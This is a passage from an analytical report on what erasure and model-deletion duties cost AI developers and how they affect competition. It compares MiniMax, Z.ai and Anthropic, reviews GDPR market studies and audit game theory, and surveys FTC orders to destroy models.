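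A developer can also pay people not to withdraw their data. *Incentivized Federated Learning and Unlearning* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2023) models this for federated learning, in which users train a shared model on their own devices and send in only the resulting updates. When users ask to leave, the operator offers money to those whose data contributes most to the model's accuracy. If it offers too much, people will threaten to leave just to collect the payment. In simulations, the scheme lowered the operator's costs by up to 54% compared with earlier schemes. Nobody has shown that this would work for a language model trained on web text, where most people in the data have no relationship with the developer. Where it does work, a developer with more cash has more control over withdrawals.

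### Three developers compared

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai have disclosed enough to fill in part of the formula. Anthropic can stand for the leading US laboratories. The comparison uses 2025 revenue and rests on these assumptions:

- **Revenue.** MiniMax earned $79 million and Z.ai $104.8 million, according to The Star's *What Zhipu and MiniMax's first post-IPO earnings say* (2026). For Anthropic, Epoch AI gives a company projection of $4.5 billion.
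- **Handling requests.** Every developer has K = $5 million, m = $100 and q = 10,000, so compliance without retraining costs each of them $6 million. These are round numbers chosen for illustration.
- **Retraining at the Chinese developers.** F is the estimated cost of all final training runs behind roughly a year of releases, about $32 million for MiniMax and $27 million for Z.ai. With r = 1, a developer therefore repeats a whole year's models once, which overstates the cost if only one model contains the data.
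- **Retraining at Anthropic.** Denain and Wu did not estimate Anthropic's final runs, so F is the $500 million they estimated for OpenAI in 2024.

| Developer | r = 0 | r = 1 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, all models | 7.6% | 48% | 170% |
| MiniMax, without its video models | 7.6% | 29% | 94% |
| Z.ai | 5.7% | 31% | 109% |
| Anthropic | 0.1% | 11% | 45% |

Anthropic has the lightest burden in every column. Its burden at r = 1 would match Z.ai's only if its runs cost about $1.4 billion, nearly three times the assumed figure.

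The size of Anthropic's advantage depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference. Without retraining, MiniMax's burden is 57 times Anthropic's, but the difference is only 7.5% of revenue, which a growing company might absorb. With four retrainings a year, MiniMax's burden is less than four times Anthropic's, but the difference is 125% of revenue. The ratio narrows because the larger developer has to repeat more expensive runs. Retraining is still much more dangerous for the small developers, since neither could keep paying more than it earns.

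Which of the two Chinese developers bears the heavier burden depends on which models they must retrain. If the duty covers everything, MiniMax does at every retraining rate. If the deleted data never went into MiniMax's video models, which account for nearly half of its estimated training costs, its F falls to about $17 million. MiniMax then still has the heavier burden at r = 0, because it has less revenue to cover the same $6 million, but Z.ai has the heavier one above about one forced retraining every two years, including at r = 1 and r = 4. This reversal is uncertain because Denain and Wu estimate that, without the video models, final runs make up between 6% and 24% of MiniMax's research computing.

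From the two Chinese developers to Anthropic, revenue rises about 49-fold and the cost of runs 17-fold, which gives an α of roughly 0.7. Three companies are too few to establish a general rule, and one of them has a borrowed F. Smaller developers might also have a high F relative to their budgets. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to skip much of the experimentation and spend a larger share of their research computing on final runs. MiniMax fits that pattern, but Z.ai does not.

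The gap is wider in newer figures. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16,956 million in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1,382 million a year earlier. Revenue thus grew twelvefold, while the cost of the most expensive training runs has roughly doubled each year, so Anthropic's F has probably grown much more slowly than its R. If F also doubled, to $1 billion, one retraining would now cost about 1.5% of annualised revenue and four would cost 6%.

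MiniMax is growing quickly too. It had revenue of $116.6 million in the first half of 2026 and spent $297 million on research and development, according to 卜, in *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%*. If final runs took the same 22.6% share of that spending as before, F would be about $134 million a year. That is a high estimate, because the share applies only to computing and the research budget also includes salaries. One retraining would bring the burden to 60% of annualised first-half revenue. But by August, annualised recurring revenue had reached $800 million, according to Caixin's *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元* (2026), and the same cost would be about 17% of that. The burden on a small developer that survives can thus fall by two thirds within months.

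### What revenue leaves out

A developer can afford less than its revenue suggests, because much of that revenue goes to serving customers. 卜 reported that MiniMax kept only 17.9% of its first-half revenue after the direct costs of its services. At that rate, repeating its 2025 runs for $32 million would take more than three quarters of a year's gross profit, before any spending on new research.

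Access to capital matters at least as much. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 but had $146.6 billion available in cash, short-term investments and credit (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes a sale of about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. A company with this much capital can pay to retrain a model and lose mainly time. MiniMax and Z.ai can also raise money on the stock market, but a forced retraining would use up a larger share of it.

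Besides money, a developer needs enough available computing power to retrain. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI, so a $500 million run would take up little more than 1% of a year's spending. Repeating MiniMax's final runs would have used 23% of its research computing for a year. MiniMax rents all of its research computing from cloud providers, and Z.ai appears to rent most of its computing. Large developers do not always have spare chips either. Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing at short notice in the third quarter and said in its filing that this cost "significantly more" than capacity under long contracts. A developer that must retrain by a fixed date may have to pay those prices, which would raise F.

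Tracing old data may be harder for large developers. A company that has trained models for ten years, bought other firms and moved its files between storage systems has more places to search, and some of its records may be missing. A new developer can label each document's origin from the start. K and m could therefore be many times higher for an established company than for a start-up, although the example uses the same values for both companies.

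Outside suppliers can reduce the fixed cost for small firms by spreading the cost of compliance software over many customers. If a compliance service charged $500,000 a year for what would cost $5 million to build, MiniMax's burden, excluding retraining, would fall from 7.6% to 1.9%. Lin and colleagues name Hirundo as one company developing unlearning tools for commercial use. Suppliers cannot spread the cost of retraining a model that only one customer owns.

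Many small AI companies build on another developer's large model instead of training their own, so their F covers at most some fine-tuning, and the original developer does much of the compliance work. They still have to handle requests about their own users' data and check the model's origins. If the original developer replaces the model after a deletion, they may also have to repeat their fine-tuning and testing. With an open-weight model, they may have to fix problems themselves, because the original developer has no control over their copy. A costly deletion duty makes building on someone else's model more attractive than training one, so the number of AI products could stay high even if the number of model developers fell.

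### When developers delete less than they should

So far the formula assumes that developers comply. A developer can avoid r·F by using a cheap unlearning method with little effort and hoping that nobody notices. In February 2026, Lin and colleagues published a game-theoretic model of this choice, with one company that runs an AI model (the operator) and one auditor.

The operator chooses how thoroughly to unlearn, measured by a number ε. For any possible outcome of training, the chance that the unlearned model matches it may differ from the chance for a properly retrained model by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance for failure. At ε = 0 the data has left no trace, and an infinite ε means that the operator has ignored the request. Thorough unlearning damages the model. The loss is

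G·η² / ε

where η is the share of the training data to be deleted and G depends on the model.

The auditor chooses how many tests to run, n. Each test costs c and misses the remaining traces with a probability of about e^(−ε), so the chance of catching the operator is 1 − e^(−nε). An operator that fails any test pays a fine p and has to unlearn again to a prescribed standard. Neither side sees the other's choice in advance. Because a secret number of tests cannot influence the operator, the auditor simply maximises expected fines minus the cost of testing, which gives

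n = ln(p·ε/c) / ε

provided that p·ε is greater than c. Otherwise testing does not pay.

The table shows where the two sides settle when the fine is 30 times the cost of a test. The figures come from the formulas, with the values for G and the prescribed standard taken from Lin and colleagues' simulations.

| Share of data to delete | Operator's ε | Tests | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
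| 1.6% | 0.05 | 8.1 | 33% |
| 3.5% | 0.09 | 11.0 | 63% |
| 25% | 0.16 | 9.8 | 79% |

As deletion requests increase, operators weaken their unlearning to preserve accuracy, accepting a higher risk of a fine. They do this because deleting twice as much data equally thoroughly causes four times the loss of accuracy. Weaker unlearning leaves clearer traces, so each test is more likely to find them. Once requests pass a certain level, the auditor can run fewer tests and still catch more violations. Lin and colleagues call this the "unlearning audit paradox". It occurs only when fines are high and a large amount of data must be deleted. If fines are low, the auditor always tests more as requests increase.

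The effect is also modest. Between the last two rows of the table, η rises sevenfold but the number of tests falls by only about a tenth. The decline starts when erasure requests cover around 3.5% of the training data. Ordinary requests affect a minute fraction of a web-scale dataset, so only a mass withdrawal would bring a large language model into that range. Lin and colleagues think their result matches practice in China, which has high fines and in 2025 reduced how often it requires audits, and in Europe, where fines are rare and some authorities have increased their audits. But this compares only two regions, with no measurement of η in either. The researchers calibrated their model on a 7,850-parameter classifier for handwritten digits, so its numbers do not transfer to commercial systems.

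The study models neither competing firms nor revenue, and Lin and colleagues leave differences between operators to future work, so it cannot show whether audits favour large developers. It does allow two inferences about small ones. First, because η is a share, a small developer that trains on its own customers' data reaches a high η quickly. If 1,000 customers contribute equally, 35 departures bring η to 3.5%. Such a developer has the strongest reason to delete carelessly and the highest risk of being caught. Second, a small developer that trains on the whole web has a tiny η and little to gain from careless unlearning.

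The other inference is that fines that rise with revenue would lead auditors to concentrate on large developers, because an auditor that behaves as in the model spends more effort where fines are higher. Small developers may then get away with weaker deletion. If the fine is the same for everyone, a small developer risks a much larger share of its revenue than a large one. The GDPR combines the two approaches, with a maximum fine of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. €20 million would have been more than a quarter of MiniMax's 2025 revenue, although authorities must keep the actual fine proportionate.

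Lin and colleagues also compared secret audits with audits in which the auditor announces the number of tests beforehand. Announcing the number allowed the auditor to commit to fewer tests and left both sides better off, the operator by up to 41%. But if the auditor cares enough about saving money, the operator responds by deleting less thoroughly, which would harm the people who asked for deletion.

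### How the terms of a rule shift the cost

A size threshold can fully exempt the smallest developers. The California Consumer Privacy Act exempts most businesses with annual revenue below roughly $27 million. With the $6 million compliance cost from the example, a developer that crossed this threshold would go from paying nothing to paying 22% of its revenue. It would need about $33 million in revenue to have as much left after compliance as it had just below the threshold. A threshold therefore helps newcomers enter the market but can discourage them from growing, unless the duty increases gradually. A $27 million threshold would not have helped MiniMax or Z.ai, which both earned well over that amount in 2025. The GDPR's right to erasure has no revenue threshold.

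What the threshold measures also matters. A small developer that scrapes the web stays below a revenue threshold but could exceed one based on the number of people in its data. The revenue threshold protects competition better, while the one based on people protects privacy better, since the harm from a leaked address does not depend on the developer's sales.

Deadlines affect r. If developers had to retrain for every batch of requests, a one-month deadline would force up to 12 runs a year, and the GDPR's extended limit of three months would force four. California's 90-day limit, which includes the extension, would also force about four. The last column of the comparison therefore shows roughly what a strict retraining duty would cost under current deadlines. Allowing a full year would reduce r to 1 and save MiniMax 122% of its 2025 revenue, compared with 33% for Anthropic. It would also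 give small developers time to book computing power at normal prices, but the people who made the requests would wait longer.

A feasibility exception can reverse the ranking. Suppose the law excuses a developer from retraining if one run costs more than 20% of its annual revenue. In the example with r = 1, a run costs MiniMax 41% of its revenue, Z.ai 26% and Anthropic 11%. MiniMax and Z.ai would be excused and pay only for handling requests, while Anthropic would still have to retrain.

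| Developer | Burden at r = 1, no exception | Burden with the exception |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 48% | 7.6% |
| Z.ai | 31% | 5.7% |
| Anthropic | 11% | 11% |

Anthropic now has the heaviest burden, although its own obligations have not changed. An exception that applied only if retraining was *technically* impossible would excuse none of the three developers if they had kept their data.

The cost to small developers depends heavily on how hard the exception is to obtain. If MiniMax had to spend $2 million on lawyers and technical experts to prove that it could not afford retraining, that would be 2.5% of its revenue. A simple test based on published accounts would be cheaper, but a developer could try to pass it by placing its model in a subsidiary with little revenue, so the law would have to count the revenue of the whole corporate group.

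The exception would also protect some people less than others. Someone whose data is in Anthropic's model could have it removed, while someone whose data is in MiniMax's would have to rely on approximate unlearning or an output filter. A regulator could narrow that difference by requiring excused developers to leave the data out of their next planned model, which would add little to their costs.

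## What earlier privacy rules did to competition

Regulators have not yet forced developers to retrain models on a large scale, so nobody can observe how doing so would change the market. But economists have studied how companies in other industries responded to privacy rules, above all the GDPR, enforced from 25 May 2018. Most of these studies find that small firms lost ground to large ones, at least for a time. They disagree about how much, and hardly any separate the effect of the duty to erase data from that of the GDPR's other duties.

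### Websites and their vendors

Most websites depend on outside vendors to sell advertising space, count visitors, host videos or connect to social media. Many of these vendors receive visitors' personal data, and under the GDPR a website can be jointly responsible for what a vendor does with that data.

In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020) counted the vendors on 27,303 popular websites. Their software loaded each site up to 14 times between May and December 2018, through a connection that appeared to be in France, and recorded which outside companies the page contacted. The average site used 14.5 vendors just before GDPR enforcement began and 12.4 a week later, a 15% drop.

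Large vendors also lost customers, but proportionally fewer. The share of sites using Google Analytics fell from 78.3% to 72.0%, and the share using Facebook's tools fell from 49.8% to 45.0%. These are relative declines of 8% and 10%, so both companies ended up with a larger share of a smaller market. The HHI, calculated from each vendor's share of all links between websites and vendors, rose by 17%.

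| Type of vendor | HHI before | HHI one week after | Change after one week | Change after 27 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | 146 | 171 | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | 348 | 436 | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | 1,892 | 1,936 | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | 4,355 | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | +3.8% | −3.6% |

The index of 146 understates the market's concentration because the study counted each Google product as a separate vendor. If Google counts as one firm, the reported market shares imply an index of roughly 860 before the deadline and 1,050 a week later, a rise of about 22%.

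Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2020), in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, found the same pattern but a weaker effect. They followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018. After the deadline, the number of outside domains that a site contacted fell by 8.1% for sites with European audiences and by 2.4% for sites with audiences elsewhere, most of which did not have to comply. Google gained market share, while the other vendors kept theirs or lost some. In later estimates from the same data, Google's share rose by only about 0.3 percentage points, from 29.7%, and the HHI rose by 16 points, from 951. This 1.7% increase in the HHI is a tenth of what Johnson and colleagues found.

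It is not clear why the two results are so far apart. Counting Google as one firm does not explain the gap, because it makes the larger estimate even larger. The location of Peukert and colleagues' crawler, in California, does not seem to explain it either. Websites may show American visitors a different page, but when Peukert and colleagues checked 775 sites with data from real users, vendor use had fallen by about 17% in both Europe and the United States. The choice of websites and the length of the comparison may matter more. Johnson and colleagues compared two scans just over a week apart, while Peukert and colleagues estimated the break in a trend over 18 months.

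### Why large vendors kept their customers

Johnson and colleagues looked at websites that had used two competing vendors and dropped one of them after the deadline. When one was Google's advertising platform, the site kept it in 98.9% of cases. Among social media vendors, sites kept Facebook in 87.2% of such cases.

The data offer little support for the earlier theoretical prediction that large companies would benefit because people more readily give consent to a name they know. Concentration rose by 17.8% among websites that used consent software and by 16.8% among those that did not. Small vendors also did not leave Europe in large numbers, and the biggest one to withdraw completely had appeared on only 101 sites. Websites decided which vendors to drop. The HHI rose by 19.3% where vendors probably handled personal data and by 5.6% where they probably did not.

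A simple model in the same study shows how fear of a fine can favour large vendors. A website's expected profit is

profit = (1 − φ − 0.04·α) · R − payments to vendors

R is the website's revenue, which grows with each vendor it uses, but by less each time. φ is the share of revenue that the website spends on the goods it sells. α is the website owner's estimate of the probability of breaking the rules and paying the maximum fine of 4% of revenue. A higher α reduces what the website gains from every vendor, so it drops those whose services were barely worth their price. In the model, these are the vendors with the highest costs, which already had the smallest market shares.

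The size of the effect depends on the type of website. For a newspaper that sells only advertising space, φ is about zero, so even a fine that is certain to be imposed lowers the bracket only from 1 to 0.96. For a shop that spends 80% of its revenue on goods, the same fine lowers the bracket from 0.20 to 0.16, a loss of a fifth of its margin.

Vendors in this model pay nothing to comply with the GDPR, and the market becomes more concentrated only because their customers worry about liability. In the earlier examples, by contrast, a fixed cost drives small developers out. The data cannot show whether websites kept Google because it had the better product or because it seemed legally safer. Convenience was probably not the reason, because websites had to do extra work to keep Google and Facebook, which had not joined the industry's common system for passing on users' consent choices.

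### Whether the effect lasted

By the end of 2018, the average website used as many vendors as before the deadline, and concentration across all vendors had returned to its earlier level. The published version of the study, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, emphasises that concentration remained higher among advertising vendors, the category that regulators had examined most closely.

Only a third of the broken links came back in 2018, which suggests that websites had not just switched vendors off until the paperwork was ready. Most of the recovery came from websites connecting to vendors they had not used before. Johnson and colleagues think that the industry's normal growth explains part of the recovery and that websites also stopped expecting fines, since regulators did not fine any website vendors that year. Differences between countries support the explanation about fines. Websites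 whose users lived mainly under lenient regulators were back to their old number of vendors by July, while those under strict regulators took until the end of the year.

Peukert and colleagues projected that recovery would take about 22 months for sites with European audiences and four months for other sites. The fall in third-party cookies, small files that let a vendor recognise a returning visitor, looked more lasting. Meanwhile, websites set more cookies of their own.

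Johnson and colleagues treat the first week as the best guide to what a strictly enforced rule would do, because that was when websites took the threat of fines most seriously. But the first week may also reflect panic among companies that did not yet know what the law required. The study had only one scan from before the deadline and no unaffected group of websites for comparison. It also counted links, so it cannot show whether large vendors earned more or raised their prices.

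### Data storage and computing

Vendor counts are a poor measure of what the GDPR cost the companies that had to comply. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, estimated that cost from a large cloud provider's records. They compared companies that used only European data centres with similar companies that used only American ones. In the second year after enforcement began, the European companies stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing than if they had followed the American trend. Their storage may still have grown, but more slowly, so the 26% gap does not necessarily mean that they deleted data.

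To turn these changes into a cost, the study, which its authors revised in February 2026, starts from how a company divides its budget between computing (C) and data (D):

log(C/D) = a + σ · log[(1 + λ) · p(D)/p(C)]

The prices p(D) and p(C) are what the company pays the cloud provider. The term a represents the company's technology, and σ measures how easily the company can replace one input with the other. λ is the hidden extra cost of holding data under the GDPR, as a share of the storage price. Demirer and colleagues first estimated σ from price changes and found values between 0.32 and 0.44, so companies can hardly substitute computing for data. They then used λ to account for the part of the European shift that neither prices nor the American trend could explain. With σ at 0.4, a 22% increase in the cost of data raises the ratio of computing to data by about 8%.

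The average λ was 22%. It was about 29% for the smallest fifth of companies and 14% for the largest fifth. λ covers only variable costs, such as handling requests and securing each additional record. The gap therefore excludes fixed costs, such as a data protection officer's salary, which are a greater burden for small companies. The comparison of three developers above assumed that they all pay the same amount per request. If small developers pay more, as these results suggest, that comparison understates their disadvantage.

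The effect on total costs was small. For software companies, data became 28% more expensive, which raised the combined cost of data and computing by 5.3%. These two inputs made up about 12% of their production costs, so total costs rose by 0.62%. Total costs rose by 0.16% for other service companies and 0.08% for manufacturers. A model developer spends a much larger part of its budget on computing. If data and computing made up 60% of its costs, the same 5.3% increase would raise its total costs by about 3%.

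These estimates assume that, without the GDPR, technology in European industries would have developed as it did in American ones. About 15% of the companies have a negative estimated λ, which the study attributes mostly to noise. The study excludes multinationals, so it does not cover the largest technology companies.

### New products and new companies

Existing companies may absorb a cost that stops others from starting. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019 in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They attribute the exit of about a third of the available apps to the GDPR and find that new app launches fell by half in the following quarters. According to MediaPost's *GDPR Has A Chilling Effect On App Development, Paper States*, the number of apps in the sample peaked at 2.8 million in the last quarter of 2017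 and was about 32% lower by the end of 2018. The peak came before enforcement, so part of the decline may have another cause.

Losing a third of all apps need not make the market much more concentrated, because that count includes abandoned apps as well as popular ones. A thousand apps that each have 0.001% of the market together add only 0.001 points to the HHI. The apps that were never launched probably matter more, since some of them might have grown. Janßen and colleagues estimated a model of demand and entry in which the GDPR reduces both app use and consumer surplus (the value people get from apps beyond what they pay) by about a third in the long run. This result is simulated and leaves out the benefits of better privacy.

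Jia, Jin and Wagman, whose work Johnson and colleagues cite, found that venture capital investment in European technology companies fell after the GDPR, and that the size of the effect varied with how strict the regulator was. Losing investment could matter more to a new AI developer than the cost of compliance, because the developer has to pay for a training run before the model earns anything.

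The closest evidence on AI companies comes from a survey of commercial AI startups, *GDPR and the Importance of Data to AI Startups* (Bessen, Impink and colleagues, 2020). Startups with customers in Europe were significantly more likely than those without to have created a new position for GDPR matters or moved resources because of the law. Training data and frequent model updates were especially important to startups that used neural networks, so a rule that interrupts either would probably affect them most. However, startups that sell in Europe may differ from the others in ways unrelated to the GDPR, and creating a compliance position does not mean that a startup lost customers.

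Some studies found no harm, or even a benefit. Lefrere and colleagues, cited by Johnson and colleagues, found that content sites used fewer vendors after the GDPR but did not produce less content. In two studies cited by Demirer and colleagues, Zhuo and colleagues detected no short-term effect on the connections between internet networks, and Aridor and colleagues found that data became more valuable to advertisers on average.

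### Compliance costs by firm size

According to survey figures collected by Demirer and colleagues, complying with GDPR cost small and medium-sized companies $1.7 million and the largest companies up to $70 million. These figures come from different surveys, so they can be compared only roughly. Between a fifth and half of the money went on staff.

An official assessment prepared for California's attorney general, published in 2019 before the state's Consumer Privacy Act took effect, forecast how much companies would initially spend to comply. It put the cost at about $50,000 for a company with fewer than 20 employees and $2 million on average for one with more than 500. That would be $5,000 per employee in a company of ten and $400 in a company of 5,000. Large companies would pay about 40 times as much as small ones, but their revenue is often hundreds or thousands of times greater, so their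 burden is lighter relative to revenue.

Small companies can avoid this disadvantage by not complying. *Unlocking growth* (Decarolis and Firullo, 2025) reports that many small and medium-sized companies do this, while larger competitors bear the full cost of compliance. Its evidence comes partly from interviews with industry experts, and Amazon, which would gain from lighter rules, funded the work. However, small companies still risk fines. Of 1,730 publicly known GDPR fines that Demirer and colleagues examined, a quarter were below €2,000 and went to small businesses.

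The experts also told Decarolis and Firullo that the technical systems cost less than interpreting the law and applying it day to day. If so, much of the burden is a fixed cost.

### Handling deletion requests

There is less evidence on deletion itself, and it covers the work and mistakes involved more than market shares. Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri (2026), in *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten*, counted 205 violations of the GDPR's right to erasure in its first five years, or one every nine days. In 41% of them, the company had misjudged whether a request was valid. Deciding what to delete is therefore a common problem, and faster databases or better unlearning would not solve it.

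Search engines have the longest experience with such decisions. In 2014, the European Court of Justice ruled that people can ask them to remove certain links from results about themselves, unless the public interest outweighs the person's privacy. Sun and colleagues report that Google and Microsoft still decide largely by hand and take about six days on average. Between 2014 and 2019, people asked Google to delist 3.2 million web addresses, often several in one request. That is roughly 640,000 addresses a year. If each took half an hour to review, a figure chosen only for illustration, the work would require about 180 full-time staff. Google can easily afford that, and a small search engine would receive far fewer requests.

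Delisting is also much easier than removing data from a model. The search engine hides a link for certain searches, while the page stays online and the rest of the index is unchanged, so delisting is technically similar to an output filter. Search engines' experience therefore shows that a company can handle large numbers of requests, but not how much retraining costs.

Some companies cannot find the data they are asked to delete. Clearview AI built a facial recognition system from billions of online photos without labelling who was in them. When people asked the company to erase their photos, it could not identify all the photos of a given person, and several regulators fined it in 2022. A developer that trains on unlabelled web text faces the same problem.

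Immediate deletion also slows systems down. Sun and colleagues cite tests in which two popular databases ran up to 20% slower when they had to erase records immediately. Google's cloud service promises to erase all copies within 180 days. A deadline that long lets a company process deletions in batches.

California's Delete Act lets residents use one state website to tell all registered data brokers to delete their information. Data brokers are companies that sell personal data about people they have no direct relationship with. Since August 2026, they have had to check the website at least every 45 days and process the requests. The penalty is $200 per request per day, so a broker that ignored 1,000 requests for 30 days could face $6 million in penalties. It is too early to tell whether brokers will merge or close as a result.

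The state runs the request system, which spares small brokers the cost of building their own. But little-known brokers lose the protection of obscurity, because people can send a broker a request without knowing its name. A similar platform for AI developers would remove the advantage that little-known companies probably have today. If 200,000 people used it and each request cost a developer $100 to handle, the developer would pay $20 million, or about 25% of MiniMax's 2025 revenue and 0.4% of Anthropic's. Automatic matching could make requests far cheaper to handle, but when a text merely mentions a common name, a person would still have to decide whether it refers to the requester.

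Search engines also offer evidence on what a company loses when it deletes data. They use logs of past searches to improve their results, and some have shortened how long they keep these logs under pressure from policymakers. Chiou and Tucker, in *Search Engines and Data Retention* (2017), found little evidence that this made later searches less accurate. A large stock of old data may therefore protect a dominant company less than people often assume. This finding may not apply to AI training data, because search engines receive new logs every day and old searches lose their value quickly, while a textbook or novel can remain useful for training for decades and isn't automatically replaced once deleted.

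### How far the findings apply to model developers

The GDPR combines erasure with many other duties, including rules on consent, security, record-keeping and reporting data breaches. None of the studies of its effect on competition measured how much of that effect came from erasure. Erasure seems to have had little to do with the shift towards Google and Facebook, which began within days of the deadline and concerned the sharing of data with vendors. Deletion duties could also have a larger effect than the whole GDPR did. Very few companies in 2018 risked having to repeat a training run costing millions of dollars, so the studies do not capture the most expensive thing a deletion rule could require.

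Customers' liability probably affects competition among AI developers in a similar way. European regulators can ask a company that builds on someone else's model whether it checked the model's origins, so a cautious company may prefer a large developer with extensive documentation, even if a smaller one has complied just as well. This preference could be weaker than it was among websites, because they used 14.5 vendors on average and could drop one and keep the rest. A company that has built its product around one model has to do a good deal of testing and adapting before it can switch.

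Enforcement should matter for deletion duties too. Websites cut vendors when they expected fines, then added new vendors when the fines did not come. Developers leave existing models in use after an erasure request, and no authority has yet tested that practice in an enforcement case. As long as developers expect the practice to go unchallenged, deletion duties will probably have little effect on the market. A first large penalty could change behaviour quickly, as the GDPR deadline did.

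The quick recovery is less likely to repeat among model developers. A website can add a vendor quickly, but a developer that has run out of money does not return when enforcement weakens. The fall in new apps and in venture investment is a better guide to this risk than the vendor index. Apps are a poor comparison in another respect, however, because many cost almost nothing to make, so a modest compliance cost can exceed their expected income. A developer that can raise $50 million to train a model will not give up because of a $50,000 legal bill, but it might because of a rule that could require a second training run.

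Higher costs for small companies also seem likely to carry over to AI developers, at least for legal advice, record-keeping and request handling, but the size of the effects may not. The 0.62% increase for software companies reflects their small spending on data and computing, and it does not include retraining. The 17% rise in vendor concentration cannot be used to predict a change in the market for models, because customers, prices and the number of competitors differ there.

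In the study by Johnson and colleagues, websites with few European users removed the most vendors when serving Europeans, probably because the maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue. A company that earns 2% of its revenue in Europe could be fined 4% of its worldwide revenue for a violation there. A developer outside Europe in that position might keep its models out of the European market. Europeans would then have fewer developers to choose from, even if none had gone out of business.

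## Orders to destroy whole models

Even the GDPR's maximum fine is only a small part of a large company's yearly revenue, whereas a developer that has to destroy its only model may lose all its revenue. Developers can budget for erasure requests because they arrive steadily. Most developers will never receive an order to delete a model, but one that does may go out of business.

The usual way to price such a risk is the expected loss:

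expected loss = p · V

Here p is the probability that a regulator or court orders the deletion in a given year, and V is the model's value to the developer. If p is 2% and V is $100 million, the expected loss is $2 million a year.

An order to destroy a model can cost one developer more than another, even if their models are worth the same and face the same risk. Suppose developers A and B each have a $100 million model and a 2% annual risk of such an order. A also sells cloud services and has $5 billion in cash, while B has only the model and $10 million. After an order, either could train an equally good model on lawful data for $30 million, losing $10 million in sales in the meantime. A retrains and loses $40 million in total. B can't afford to retrain, and few investors would lend to a company that has just lost its only product, so it loses the full $100 million. A's expected loss is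 therefore $0.8 million a year, compared with $2 million for B.

B pays more to borrow even if no order ever comes, because a lender that would get nothing back after an order must charge a higher rate to earn the same on average. A lender that would charge 8% without the risk needs 1.08/0.98 − 1, or about 10.2%. On a loan of $50 million, the difference is $1.1 million a year. A pays no such premium, because it can repay its loans from its other business. Over ten years, B's chance of receiving at least one order is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. Insurance could spread the loss, but insurers have very few past orders from which to estimate the probability of an order.

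### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) introduced the remedy in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had gathered data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an app that claimed not to collect identifiable information. The FTC gave the company ten days to delete the data and everything made from it, "including any algorithms or equations". *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces how the agency then used similar wording against other companies.

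| Company and year | Kind of company | Models it had to delete | Main product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Political consultancy, already bankrupt | Any derived from the Facebook data | Probably, but the company had closed |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Photo-app developer | Any developed with users' face data | Partly: it powered an app feature and served business customers |
| WW International (Kurbo), 2022 | International weight-loss company | Any developed with data from children using the Kurbo app | No |
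| Ring, 2023 | Camera maker owned by Amazon | Any developed by reviewing certain customer videos, unless deletion was technically infeasible | No |
| Edmodo, 2023 | Online education platform | Any developed with unlawfully collected children's data | No |
| Rite Aid, 2024 | National pharmacy chain | Any derived from photos and videos in its face recognition system | No |
| Avast, 2024 | Antivirus software company | Any based on customers' browsing data | No |

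The last column is a judgement based on what each company sold, since the orders don't state what the models were worth. The FTC included similar terms in orders against X-Mode in 2024 and against Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics in January 2025. These companies sold location data, so the "data products" they had to delete were probably closer to their main business.

Some of the orders may have destroyed very little. Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never answered the complaint, according to the Benton Institute's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica*. Lee (2025), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, notes that the FTC did not allege that WW had trained any model on the children's data. Rite Aid bought its face recognition technology from outside vendors and did not develop models, so Lee concludes that it lost nothing under this part of the order.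 Everalbum is the clearest case in the table of a working company that had to give up a model it sold. But that model was a specialised face recognition tool, which is much cheaper to replace than a frontier language model.

As of early December 2026, no regulator or court appears to have ordered a leading foundation model developer to delete one of its main models. Wilf-Townsend found in 2025 that no court had yet ruled on model deletion as a remedy. The FTC had obtained its deletion orders through settlements, except for the uncontested order against Cambridge Analytica.

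The FTC was also more lenient in several cases against the largest technology companies. In 2019, it fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube but did not make it destroy the recommendation algorithm. In 2023, it accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings from its Alexa devices and using them to train speech recognition. The resulting order barred Amazon from using deleted recordings to create or improve models in the future, but let it keep the models it had already trained. Texas asked a court to make Meta destroy algorithms trained on unlawfully collected face data, then settled without that condition. In its copyright suit against OpenAI, the New York Times has asked for the destruction of all GPT models trained on its articles.

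Regulators elsewhere, including those in Europe, have similar powers. Lee reports that in January 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model it had trained on data about roughly 40 million users of another service, KakaoPay. The model estimated how likely each user was to run short of money. Alipay is a very large company, but it makes its money from payments, not from that model.

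### Why a fine may not be enough

Supporters of model deletion argue that a large company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business. When the FTC fined Google over YouTube, Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented, partly because the fine did not remove the value that the unlawful data had added to Google's algorithm. Deleting the data afterwards does not remove that value either, and the trained model can help train its successor. Wilf-Townsend adds that a model may keep revealing private information or producing unwanted inferences about people, which a payment for past harm does not stop.

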